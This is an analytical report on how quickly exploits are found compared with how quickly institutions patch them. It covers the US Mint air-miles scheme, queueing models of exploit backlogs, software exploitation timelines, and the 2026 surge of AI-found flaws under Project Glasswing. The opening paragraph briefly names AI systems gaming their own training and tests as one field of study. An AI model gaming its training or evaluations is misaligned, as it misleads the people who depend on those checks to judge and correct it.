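# How fast institutions patch exploits compared with how fast exploits are found

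## What counts as an exploit and a patch, and how the race is timed

An exploit uses a system or rule for gain in a way its makers did not intend. The term comes from computer security, where it means a method of attacking a program through a flaw, but tax codes, search engines and loyalty schemes also have exploits, many of them legal. The institution that owns the rule usually responds with a patch, which is any change that stops the exploit from working, such as a software update, a mail filter, a new ranking formula or an amendment to a statute. People then look for new exploits, and the time each side takes determines how many are open at any moment. There is enough dated evidence to time both sides in eight fields: software flaws, software flaws found by AI, spam and phishing, payment fraud, search rankings, marketed tax schemes, dividend tax refunds, and AI systems that game their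 own training and tests.

Schneier (2021), in *The Coming AI Hackers*, applied the idea to rules of every kind. He defines a "hack" as something a system allows but its designers neither intended nor foresaw, and he distinguishes it from a mere mistake. For example, a typing error in a 2017 US tax law classed military death benefits as earned income, which left bereaved families with surprise bills. This was a bug, but it couldn't be exploited because nobody could profit from it. Some exploits are never patched. In Schneier's *The Big Idea*, the curved hockey stick starts as a trick and becomes part of the game, whereas Formula One banned six-wheeled cars in 1983. Institutions have to decide whether they object to an exploit, which also takes time.

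An optimizer is a person, firm or program that searches for whatever scores or pays best under the rules as enforced. It can do this without being hostile or even knowing what the rules are for. Adaptive oversight means watching for exploits and correcting the rules or the system after each one is found. Every new exploit therefore works for a while, and the question is how long.

### Free air miles from the US Mint

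In June 2008 the United States Mint began selling one-dollar coins to the public at face value, with free shipping, hoping that people would spend them. The Mint accepted credit cards, and travellers realised they could buy coins on a card that earned air miles, deposit the coins in a bank, pay the card bill with the deposit and keep the miles. One of them claimed to have bought $800,000 worth of coins, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Mint blocks frequent fliers' scheme to collect easy miles*.

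Officials noticed the exploit that same summer because a few customers kept placing very large orders and coins were turning up at banks still in the Mint's packaging, according to WYSO's public radio report *How Frequent Fliers Exploit a Government Program to Get Free Trips* (2011). The first patch took more than a year. From November 2009 the Mint wrote to about 75 buyers, some of whom had legitimate reasons for their orders, such as running a laundromat. It barred about 20 who could not explain their orders and capped orders at 1,000 coins every ten days. A spokesman also promised a permanent fix that would treat the purchases as cash advances, which rarely earn points. That fix either never took effect or did not work, because in July 2011 a travel blogger was still earning miles by ordering at the cap, which allowed about $36,500 of coins a year. On July 22, 2011 the Mint stopped accepting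 cards, as Numismatic News' *Mint ends credit sales for Direct Ship* reported.

The cap was a point fix, which blocked one form of the exploit, the huge order, but left open a close variant, repeated small orders. Ending card sales was a structural fix, one that removes a whole class of exploits or the profit in them, because buyers who pay by cheque earn no miles regardless of when they pay.

A patch can also push exploiters from the closed route to one still open, which is called displacement. Anyone who watches only the closed route will then overestimate how well the patch worked. Orders for the Native American dollar, which the Mint had at first sold without any limit, fell from 88.7 million in 2009 to 52 million in 2010, while coins shipped under the whole programme rose from 85.2 million in fiscal 2009 to 90.7 million in fiscal 2010 (Mint News Blog, 2011). This pattern is consistent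 with buyers moving from that coin to the others, but it is weak evidence. The two series cannot cover exactly the same coins, because the 2009 figure for one coin is higher than the figure for the entire programme.

### Seven dates and the intervals between them

An exploit has seven dates: when the weakness opens, when someone finds it, when someone first uses it, when the institution notices, when it issues a patch, when the patch takes effect, and when a variant appears that works despite the patch. The table gives a name to each interval between consecutive dates, using the coins as the example.

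| Interval | From | To | Dollar coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery time | weakness opens | someone finds it | weeks at most |
| Preparation time | someone finds it | first use | close to nothing |
| Detection time | first use | institution notices | weeks at most |
| Repair time | institution notices | patch issued | over a year to the first letters, about three years to the end of card sales |
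| Deployment lag | patch issued | patch in force | none to speak of |
| Workaround time | patch | a variant works | no recorded date; buyers were ordering at the cap by July 2011 |

The exposure window runs from the first use of an exploit until the patch is in force for most of those it protects. It is the sum of detection time, repair time and deployment lag. For the coins, the window was about three years, nearly all of it repair time.

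The idea goes back to Schneier (2000), who in *Full Disclosure and the Window of Exposure* counted the window as open until users had installed the patch, and observed that some never do. The definition therefore requires only that most users install it, because a window that stayed open until every user had done so would rarely close. In *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle*, CERT/CC, which coordinates the handling of software flaws, likewise separates the date a fix is ready from the date it is deployed. A vendor that runs the software itself, as with a web service, can deploy a fix without waiting for customers. The Mint was in that position, and its July 2011 statement, reprinted in The Points Guy's *RIP Free Miles and Points Courtesy of the US Mint*, cancelled even the orders already open.

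The dates do not always fall in this order, and *Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, 2000) gives the same warning about its own early model of a flaw's life. An institution may find and patch a weakness before anyone uses it, which leaves no exposure window, or the attack may come first. In software, a flaw that attackers use before a patch exists is called a zero-day, and time to exploit is the number of days between a flaw's disclosure or patch and its first known use in an attack. That number is negative if the attack came first.

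### How many exploits are open at once

A theorem about queues connects the length of the window to the number of exploits open at any time. Little (2011), in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, states it as

L = λW

where, for customers in a shop, L is the average number inside, λ (lambda) the average rate at which they arrive and W the average time each one stays. For exploits, L is the average number open, λ the rate of discovery and W the average time each stays usable.

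The law can be proved by plotting the number of open exploits against time over a period of length T that begins and ends with none open. If A is the area under the line, the average number open is A/T. If N exploits appeared in the period, the rate of discovery is N/T. Each exploit adds one day to the area for every day it stays open, so the average stay is A/N. Multiplying the rate of discovery by the average stay gives A/T, the average number open. The result doesn't depend on how regularly exploits appear or the order in which the institution deals with them. Over an unlimited horizon, the law also requires the long-run averages to exist and be finite, which they do in a stable system.

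In a hypothetical example, if people find 10 new exploits a month and each stays open for 1.5 months, then 15 are open on average. If discovery rises to 100 a month and each exploit still stays open for 1.5 months, 150 are open. To get back to 15, the institution has to cut the average time open to a tenth of what it was, or about 4.5 days.

### When the backlog grows without limit

Whether a window of 4.5 days is achievable depends on patching capacity and can't be determined from Little's law alone. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) divides a flaw's lifespan into the time until someone discovers it, the wait in the patching queue and the time patching takes. If flaws join the queue at random at a rate γ (gamma) and one team fixes them in order of arrival at an average rate μ (mu), the wait and the repair together take an average of 1/(μ − γ), as long as γ is less than μ.

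If the invented institution hears of each exploit at once, receives 30 a quarter and can fix 32, the average time to a fix is 1/(32 − 30), or half a quarter, which is the 1.5 months of the example. One more exploit a quarter halves the spare capacity and doubles the average time to three months. At 33 a quarter, the backlog grows by about one exploit every quarter for as long as the rates last, so the time to a fix has no stable average. At 300 a quarter, the backlog grows by 268 every quarter, and the institution would need to be able to fix about 320 a quarter to return to its earlier average backlog of 15.

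Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, reaches the same condition for company networks. The backlog grows without limit when the long-run flow of exploits that need fixing exceeds the long-run capacity to fix them. One bad year doesn't show that this condition holds, because a sudden rise in discovery may only be draining a stock of old weaknesses, and would then be temporary. The lasting load comes from new weaknesses, which every change to a running system can introduce.

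Patches can also create the need for more patches. *Security Fix Dynamics* (Beale, 2026) reports that every hundred fixes made to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, from 2018 to 2023 needed 7.6 follow-up fixes within two years. At that rate, follow-up fixes add about 8 per cent to the repair work, which is harder to absorb without spare capacity.

Software organisations seem to have little spare capacity for fixing issues. Stucke (2026), in *Rethinking Vulnerability Remediation as a Capacity Allocation Problem*, examined 2,000 issues from each of two large open-source organisations, Apache and Mozilla. About 94 per cent of the Apache issues and nearly all of the Mozilla ones entered queues where work arrived at least as fast as people finished it. These issues took roughly three times as long to resolve as those in shrinking queues. Stucke notes that taking the most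 serious issues first can protect a small class of them but does not reduce the total backlog.

### What the measurements miss

Exploit counts leave out any exploit that nobody notices. In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, Bilge and Dumitras (2013) searched the download records of 11 million computers for malicious files that had appeared before the flaw they used became public. They found 18 flaws exploited this early, and for 11 of them nobody had previously known of such an early attack. Their method also missed about eight zero-days each year that analysts already knew of. Counting patches instead does not solve the problem, because it measures only how many fixes are finished. As Beale points out, that number differs from the number of problems arriving exactly when the repairers are under strain.

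A subtler problem is that many studies include only flaws that someone has attacked, since only those have a date of first use. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, drew 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation from a database of more than 418,000 records. Such samples leave out flaws that an institution fixed before anyone attacked them, which makes the institution look slower than it is.

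Cases that are still open have the opposite effect. Suppose (invented numbers again) that an institution has closed six exploits after an average of 20 days, and that four more are still open after 200 days. The closed cases average 20 days, but the true mean for all ten must be at least 92. Statisticians call the open cases right-censored, and *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026) handles them with a standard tool, the Kaplan–Meier estimator. At each date on which a fix appears, the estimator takes the share of still-open flaws that did not get fixed, then multiplies these shares together to estimate the chance that a flaw is still unfixed after a given time. A flaw with no fix counts as open until the study ends. This works if the researcher knows which flaws are open, but often nobody does. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found dated evidence of a patch for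 only 15.7 per cent of their flaws, and many of the others surely have patches whose dates no one recorded.

Means and medians can differ widely. In an earlier study cited by Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, Householder and colleagues put the median time until someone published working attack code at 2 days and the mean at 91. In Stucke's Apache data, the mean time to resolve an issue was 10.7 times the median. The median describes the typical case, but Little's law uses the mean to calculate the stock of open exploits, so a few that stay open for years can make up most of it.

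The greatest risk of error probably comes from choosing when to start and stop the clock. "Time to patch" may start at the first attack, the report to the vendor, public disclosure or the day a catalogue listed the flaw, and it may stop when a patch exists or when people have installed it. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found 59 flaws whose first recorded patch came after the first recorded exploitation, by a median of 7.6 days. For 50 of the 59, though, the starting date was a catalogue listing, and the attacks may have begun well before. Small dating errors can change the results substantially. In an early run of their analysis, they counted the publication of attack code as an actual attack, and correcting this reduced the median gap from 39.5 days to 10.6. In another case, a 21-day interval looked like 744 days because someone had added a new flaw to an old advisory.

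### Speed and harm

A long window of exposure can cause little harm. In 2000, Schneier drew the window as a curve of risk over time and aimed to reduce the area under it. The height of the curve depends on how many people can use the exploit, and it can change abruptly. After the flaws that Bilge and Dumitras studied became public, the volume of attacks on them rose by as much as five orders of magnitude, so attacks in the week after disclosure could do more damage than those in the months before it.

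Harm varied just as much between flaws. Fifteen of the 18 each affected fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. Another let the Conficker worm infect about 370,000 machines in a little over two months before anyone detected the worm. The Mint's window stayed open for about three years. In the first half of that time, the Mint estimated that fewer than 1 per cent of about 40,000 orders came from people collecting miles. The losses fell mostly on the banks that paid for the miles.

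## Software flaws: how long until a fix is written and installed

The dates of software flaws are better recorded than those of most exploits, because a public register numbers the flaws and vendors date their patches. To fix a flaw, the vendor has to write a patch and then everyone who runs the software has to install it, which often takes longer than writing it.

### From private report to installed patch

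A researcher who finds a flaw usually reports it to the vendor in private. The vendor, or another authorised body, reserves a number for it in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, the public register of software flaws. The vendor then writes and tests a patch and releases it with an advisory, and the CVE entry appears at about the same time. The people who run the software then install the patch. Secrecy before release protects users while no patch exists, but it also lets vendors delay. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, therefore gives vendors 90 days to produce a patch before it publishes the flaw.

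Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, found that CVE entries became public an average of 40 days after their numbers were reserved. In *Think Fast*, Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan (2020) studied 60 exploited flaws from 2018 and 2019 for Mandiant, a firm that investigates break-ins. For 59 per cent of them, the vendor released a patch on the day the flaw became public. The average gap between disclosure and patch was about nine days, but a few slow cases raised it, such as a Windows flaw that was public for five months before Microsoft patched it.

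Vendors do most of their work on a fix before disclosure, so these gaps understate how long it takes. According to Ryan Schoen's *A walk through Project Zero metrics* (2022), vendors took an average of 52 days in 2021 to fix the flaws that Project Zero reported, down from about 80 three years earlier. They move faster when they know of attacks. Duo's *Time-to-Exploit* reports that Mandiant counted 153 zero-days among the flaws disclosed in 2021 and 2022. Vendors patched 101 of them within a week of the first known attack, but about 23 per cent took more than a month.

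A published patch also helps attackers, who can compare the program before and after the update. The changed code usually leads them to the flaw. Brumley and colleagues automated much of this work in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (2008), producing exploits for five Microsoft programs from their patches within minutes. In the sample that Metrick and colleagues studied, attackers used two flaws within hours of the patch. More attackers can also start using a flaw once it is public. One North Korean group was using a flaw in Adobe's Flash Player by September 2017, months before it became public. Within eight days of disclosure a Russian group was using it too, and within about a month so were financially motivated criminals and another North Korean group.

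Keeping the patch quiet would not help, because attackers can download whatever users can. The outcome depends on how many machines have the patch by the time the exploit spreads. Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction* (2026), a reissue of an older study, compared the spread of patches with the spread of attacks over about 15 months. Attacks reached half of their peak spread in about two and a half months, and attackers had the advantage for about nine of the 15 months. When exploit code came out before the patch, attackers had the advantage for 12 months.

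Some patches fail to stop attacks even on machines where they are installed. On July 8, 2025, Microsoft patched two flaws in SharePoint, its document-sharing server, but the fix proved too narrow. By July 18, the security firm Eye Security was seeing attacks with a variant of the exploit that bypassed the patch, so attackers had taken at most ten days to get around it. At least two groups used the variant before Microsoft released a stronger patch later that month, and three more used it afterwards, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026).

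### A mean time to exploit of minus seven days

Mandiant's mean time to exploit is the most quoted measure of attackers' speed. Help Net Security reports it as 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, takes the latest figure to mean that attackers routinely exploit flaws before a patch is released.

Mandiant's analysts average the number of days from a flaw's patch to its first known attack, counting attacks before the patch as negative. (Some summaries count from disclosure instead, which often falls on the same day as the patch.) The average includes only flaws that were attacked, which are a small minority, so it is not the time an organisation has to patch a typical flaw.

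The mean can also be negative when most attacks come after the patch. Suppose attackers first use seven flaws 2, 5, 8, 10, 15, 20 and 30 days after the patch, and three others 20, 50 and 90 days before it. The mean is (90 − 160)/10, or −7 days, while the median is 6.5 days after the patch.

Mandiant's samples contain a larger share of zero-days than this example does. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports that 97 of the 138 flaws in the 2023 sample were zero-days. But very late attacks distort a mean as much as very early ones do. The flaws that Metrick and colleagues studied included two, numbered in 2010 and 2012, that attackers first used in 2019. A single gap of seven years in a set of 60 adds about 43 days to the mean. The 2023 sample contained only flaws disclosed that year, and Mandiant published its analysis in October 2024, so no gap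 in the sample could be that long. This difference in sampling would have lowered the mean even if attackers had not sped up.

The share of patched flaws that attackers exploit within a month is a better measure of speed than the mean. The table shows both, with shares calculated from figures in Metrick and colleagues, Duo and CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* (2024).

| Period | Flaws in sample | Mean time to exploit | Zero-days | Of the rest, first attacked within a month of the patch |
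|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 60 | 63 days | 58% | about 64% |
| 2021–22 | 246 | 32 days | 62% | about 31% |
| 2023 | 138 | 5 days | 70% | 56% |

The last column has no clear trend, and it is based on only about 25, 93 and 41 flaws. The fall in the mean up to 2023 therefore seems to come more from a rising share of zero-days and the loss of very late cases than from faster attacks on patched software. The number of zero-days has not kept rising since 2023. Google counted 100 used in attacks that year, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025 (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026).

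Small choices of method also change the mean. Seven flaws in the 2021–22 sample had no patch, so the analysts counted the days only up to the end of the year. Duo notes that without that cut-off, the mean would have been 20 days instead of 32.

Flashpoint, another security firm, measures from disclosure to the first observed attack. Its average fell from 745 days in 2020 to 44 in 2025, according to Black Hat Middle East and Africa's *From 745 days to 44*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Time to Exploit Plummets as N-Day Flaws Dominate* (2026) reports that more than 80 per cent of the attacked flaws in Flashpoint's data were already public when attackers first used them. Both firms report a large fall in the mean, but their figures for 2025 are 51 days apart, and only Flashpoint's is positive. If Flashpoint groups flaws by the year of disclosure, part of its decline is an artefact too, because the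 slowest attacks on recent flaws haven't happened yet.

### Most flaws are never attacked

VulnCheck, a company that tracks attacks on software, found 884 flaws for which the first evidence of an attack appeared in 2025 (Garrity, *State of Exploitation 2026*, 2026). For about 29 per cent of them, the attack came on or before the day the CVE entry was published, up from about 24 per cent in 2024. Some of these were not zero-days. Garrity told Infosecurity Magazine (*Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*, 2026) that attacks sometimes come after a public advisory but before the CVE entry.

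*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the share of attacked flaws that were attacked early fell back slightly, to about 23 per cent, in the first half of 2026. Over the same period, the median time from CVE publication to evidence of an attack fell from 120 days to 80. Eighty days is still enough time for most organisations to install a patch, if they know which one matters.

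In the first half of 2026, the number of newly attacked flaws was about 1.4 per cent of the number of newly published ones, down from a peak of 2.7 per cent in late 2023. This ratio is not the chance that attackers will ever use a given flaw, because many of the flaws attacked in 2026 were published years earlier. *Introducing the 2026 VulnCheck Exploit Intelligence Report* (Condon, 2026) reports that attackers had used only 1 per cent of the flaws numbered in 2025 by the end of that year.

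The ratio of attacked to published flaws fell because published flaws rose by 45 per cent on the previous half-year, as AI tools found more of them, while attacked flaws rose by 10 per cent. About 200 flaws were attacked within 31 days of publication, much the same as in 2024 (196) and 2025 (194). Garrity cautions that many attacks come months or years after publication, so attackers may yet use more of the newly published flaws.

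An organisation that could identify the dangerous 1 or 2 per cent of flaws in advance could keep up with little trouble. Public attack code is one clue, and the security firm Tenable found it for only 2.6 per cent of the flaws published between January 2024 and September 2025. But in its 2023 analysis, Mandiant found no consistent link between when attack code was released and when the first attack occurred, and judged that the difficulty of an exploit and its value to attackers mattered more. Many organisations instead wait for evidence of attacks, by which time they are already behind.

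### How long organisations take to install a patch

The US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers have used. Verizon's annual breach report for 2026 examined how more than 13,000 organisations dealt with these flaws. The organisations fully fixed 26 per cent of the flaws in 2025, down from 38 per cent a year earlier, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* (2026). The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43, and the median number of listed flaws an organisation had to fix rose from 11 to 16. The 43 days probably describe mainly the quarter or so of fixes that were finished, in which case the true median is longer.

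The report covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that this was before the surge in flaws found by AI. Organisations were already patching more slowly because of the number of flaws they had to fix before that surge.

The security company Qualys supplied Verizon with more than a billion records, each for one flaw on one machine. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that in 2025, 35 per cent of affected machines still had a flaw four weeks after CISA listed it, up from 27 per cent in 2024. Yet the median time from detecting a flaw on a machine to fixing it stayed at nine days. That is compatible with Verizon's 43 days, because an organisation has fully fixed a flaw only once it has dealt with every affected machine.

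Meanwhile, the number of these records rose over four years from 68.7 million to 527.3 million, and the number still open after four weeks rose from 31 million to 184 million. Verizon's researchers suggest that there may be a limit to how fast patching can go, which they call a "speed of light". IT Brew's *By the numbers* (2026) reports that Alex Pinto, the Verizon report's lead author, called patching faster "impossible". Abbasi agrees and recommends automated repair, which Qualys sells.

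In the same figures, organisations closed about 38 million records within four weeks in the first year and about 343 million in the last. This ninefold increase doesn't support the idea of a fixed ceiling on the number of patches, although some of it may come from Qualys scanning more machines. The share of records still open after four weeks fell over the whole period, from about 45 per cent to 35. Progress in the first week does seem limited. Even the best organisations fix only 30 to 40 per cent of the affected machines in that time, which suggests that the delay lies mostly in the steps before installation.

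Before installing a patch, staff have to work out which flaws matter and which machines have them. They also test the patch, because it may break programs that depend on the old behaviour. Many servers have to restart, so the work waits for scheduled downtime, and someone has to approve it. In a large company, many teams have to coordinate before anything changes, as a manager at the security firm Bugcrowd told CPO Magazine. Skipping the tests can cause widespread failures. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update straight to its customers' machines, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed, by Microsoft's estimate.

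Some machines stay unpatched because nobody knows who is responsible for them. Apache published a patch for a flaw in Struts, its software for building websites, on March 7, 2017. Two days later the credit bureau Equifax sent its staff a warning. The mailing list was out of date, so the people who should have installed the patch never got the message, and a scan missed the vulnerable server, according to a 2018 report by the US Government Accountability Office. Attackers broke in that May and took data on at least 145.5 million people before Equifax noticed at the end of July.

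Organisations can gain time by patching likely targets before CISA lists them. They did this for 63.7 million of the Qualys records in 2025, 30 per cent more than the year before. But the total number of records grew faster, so the share patched in advance fell from 16.6 to 12.1 per cent.

CISA (2026) responded in June 2026 with a directive that makes federal agencies fix high-risk flaws quickly and lets them defer the rest. CyberScoop reports that agencies have three days to fix a flaw that meets all four of the directive's criteria. According to Garrity, these concern whether attackers are using the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, how much damage it does and whether the machine is exposed to the public. Agencies had 180 days, until early December 2026, to start meeting the deadlines. The median in the Qualys data is nine days, so agencies will probably have to shorten or skip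 some of the usual steps to meet the three-day deadline.

### Software that updates itself

Consumer software avoids most of these steps by installing its own patches. In *Why Silent Updates Boost Security* (2009), Duebendorfer and Frei compared web browsers using the version numbers they send to Google's servers. Chrome, which updated itself without asking, had 97 per cent of its active users on the newest version within 21 days of a release. Firefox, which downloaded the update but asked before installing it, reached 85 per cent. Safari reached 53 per cent, and Opera, whose users had to download and install the new version themselves, reached 24 per cent. The figures are old, and each browser had different users, but the less work a browser left to its users, the more of them had the newest version.

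After developers fix a browser flaw, users still have to wait for the next release. In Schoen's data for 2019 to 2021, Chrome's developers took an average of 5.3 days to put a fix into the public source code and another 24.6 days to ship it to users. For WebKit, the engine inside Safari, the averages were 11.6 and 61.1 days. During the second interval, attackers could read the fix before users could install it. In 2023, Google began shipping Chrome security updates weekly to shorten this gap.

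Businesses often turn off automatic updates on their servers because an update might break something, and much network equipment needs someone to schedule a restart. Attackers have shifted toward business technology. Charrier and colleagues found that it accounted for 43 of the 90 zero-days of 2025, the highest number and share on record. In VulnCheck's 2025 data, the most common targets were firewalls and other devices at the edge of company networks. Attackers may be moving away from software that patches itself, but these devices are also attractive because they give access to a whole network and often can't run the programs that detect intruders.

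### Does fixing flaws use up the supply?

In the 2000s, researchers argued about whether finding and fixing flaws made software safer. Eric Rescorla doubted it in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004). When a defender finds and publishes a flaw, attackers learn of it too and go after everyone who hasn't patched. This harm is justified if attackers would soon have found the flaw anyway, or if each fix leaves noticeably fewer flaws to find. Neither condition holds if a program has so many flaws that two people rarely find the same one. Rescorla looked at the dates of reported flaws in four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, for signs that discoveries were slowing. He found no clear decline and could not rule out a constant rate, though he acknowledged that the data were rough.

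Ozment and Schechter used better data in *Milk or Wine* (2006). They studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put unusual effort into security, and traced each flaw reported over seven and a half years to the version that introduced it. This let them separate old flaws from those introduced with new code. They found strong statistical evidence that reports of old flaws were declining, which suggests that fewer remained. But the decline was slow. Old flaws had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years, and 38 per cent of the reported flaws had been introduced after the study period began. The result may not apply to software whose developers audit it less, and reports could also have fallen because fewer people were looking.

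Rescorla's other condition, that attackers and defenders find the same flaws, was harder to test, because people who keep flaws secret rarely share their records. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), by Ablon and Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, drew on such records. It studied more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016 that relied on flaws unknown to the vendor when their owners found them. The flaws stayed secret for 6.9 years on average. A quarter became public within a year and a half, and another quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years. By Little's law, a group that finds ten such flaws a year would hold about 69 at any time. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 per cent of the stock. On these figures, a flaw that a defender finds is seldom one that a particular attacker holds.

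Herr, Schneier and Morris estimated a higher rate in *Taking Stock* (2017). They counted duplicate reports in the records of heavily examined software such as Chrome, Firefox and Android, and estimated that 15 to 20 per cent of flaws were each found independently by at least two people within a year. Both estimates can be right, because Ablon and Bogart could not see a second discovery that also stayed secret, and people who collect secret flaws may prefer ones that others are unlikely to find. Both rates date from when people did nearly all the searching, and AI systems that search the same code could find the same flaws much more often.

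## Software flaws found by AI in 2026

In 2026, AI systems found software flaws much faster than people had before, but people still did most of the work of checking the flaws, fixing them and installing the fixes. The year is therefore close to a natural experiment in speeding up discovery alone. On CyberGym, an academic test of flaw-finding, language models found under 20 per cent of the flaws at the start of 2025 and over 85 per cent in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

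The number of publicly recorded flaws also grew quickly. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 93,450 CVE entries published in 2026 by November 9. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* puts the total above 100,000 by mid-November, more than double the figure for all of 2025. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume.

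### Project Glasswing

The best-documented search for flaws is Project Glasswing, which the AI company Anthropic launched on April 7, 2026. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public because the model's safeguards against misuse were too weak. The aim was to let defenders search important software before attackers had equally capable models. The project began with twelve partners and later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. Early partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation.

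Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by May 22, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws. Several partners said they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. Partners mostly fix their own software without publishing details, so outsiders can't check these figures. The project's other half, which outsiders can follow, is Anthropic's scanning of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain.

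The model first flags a possible flaw, called a candidate. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce it, assesses its severity and writes a report for the maintainers, the people who look after the program. Anthropic normally publishes the details 90 days later or about 45 days after a patch, whichever comes first. Some maintainers ask for unchecked candidates and receive them directly.

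### What the fix counts include

In its May update, Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Across all severity levels, it had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches, according to the dashboard text quoted by Openwall (2026), a security mailing list. Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches: most reports were still early in their 90-day disclosure window, some maintainers patch without announcing it, and the reports were adding to the workload of already overworked maintainers. Schneier wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that there was "something fishy about the data".

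The later counts come from Anthropic's dashboard of totals and its ledger, which has one entry per finding. The September figures are from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), which took them from both.

| Date in 2026 | Candidates | Reported to maintainers | Patched, by the dashboard | Marked fixed in the ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 22 | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 | no count |
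| Early September | 26,153 | about 2,300 in the ledger | 421 | 202 |
| November 2 | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 | 217 |

VulnCheck's November review used the last column and reported that Anthropic had marked only 217 findings fixed, 15 of them since September, which it called "a staggering failure". *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) adds that the ledger listed another 4,866 findings as reported to maintainers. But the dashboard listed 629 patches on the same date, and *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that these include the 217. The dashboard's count rose by 208 between September and November, compared with 15 for the ledger's.

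The gap probably comes from the secrecy period. A ledger entry shows only a coded fingerprint at first, and the project's name appears when the disclosure window closes. Garrity could trace the 202 fixed entries in September to 113 projects, which suggests that an entry is labeled "fixed" only once its details are public. If so, the November 2 count would still have listed a flaw patched in October as reported rather than fixed.

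Some of the 4,866 reports will never need a patch. According to Anthropic (2026), 3,225 of them went directly to maintainers and may include false alarms. Others describe real bugs that maintainers chose not to fix, for example because nobody can normally reach the affected code. Anthropic also has to search for unannounced patches and probably misses some. However, a bug counts as patched once maintainers release a fix, which users may not have installed.

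Duplicates in the ledger jumped from two to 1,670 in two months, mostly because of double counting. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own. VulnCheck, which noted the jump, took it as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic held on to them. Better evidence of this is that maintainers had already patched at least 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them. That count covers only flaws whose details were public by September.

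Even on the more generous count, flaws were reported much faster than they were patched. Between May 22 and November 2, the number of reported flaws rose by about 150 a week and the number of patched ones by about 23. The patching rate was roughly the same before and after September. The number of reports with no known patch tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. If they all needed a patch, clearing them at 23 a week would take nearly four years.

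The 90-day window no longer explains much of the shortfall in patches. By November, all 1,596 reports sent by May 22 were well over 90 days old. Even if all 629 patches had been for flaws in those reports, about 60 per cent of them would still have had no known patch. Most of the reports were unchecked, though, so the share of real flaws left unpatched is probably lower.

### Where the work piles up

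The first backlog is in checking candidate flaws. By November the security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates, or 17 per cent, and confirmed 6,009 as real. They had sent maintainers reports on 1,862. Some of the rest were duplicates, but Anthropic acknowledges that it lacks the capacity to report many confirmed flaws.

The firms' confirmation rate of 94 per cent is compatible with maintainers' complaints about quality, because a real bug may not matter much for security. The developers of wolfSSL, a cryptography library, judged 72 of 74 reports valid, yet only five became CVE entries. By early November the curl project, which develops a data-transfer program, had published 34 reports, of which 19 were not security flaws, six were of low severity and nine still awaited a verdict. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both the model and the maintainers, the model rated 91.5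 per cent as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way. Maintainers still can't simply ignore the reports. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, credited Anthropic's scanner with finding one of the program's worst flaws of recent years.

By May, several maintainers had told Anthropic that they were overloaded, and some had asked it to report flaws more slowly so that they had time to design patches. On October 26, curl stopped accepting private reports of low- and medium-severity flaws because of what its developers called an "avalanche" of reports. People now have to file these as public issues, which saves the developers the effort of handling them in secret but lets attackers read them before a fix exists.

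On October 8, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner in response to its own backlog of findings waiting to be checked. The Service sends reports to projects that sign up, and no human reviews the reports first. Cornelißen (2026), in *OSS Scanner*, reports that professional testers checked a sample of 97 serious findings from an early version and judged 85 fit to report, 11 real but duplicates and one false. He objects that the scanner moves the checking to the people who also have to write the fix. Unreviewed reports have no deadline, so a real flaw can sit unnoticed in a maintainer's inbox. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends the service for projects that already keep up with verified reports, which leaves out small volunteer projects with the longest queues.

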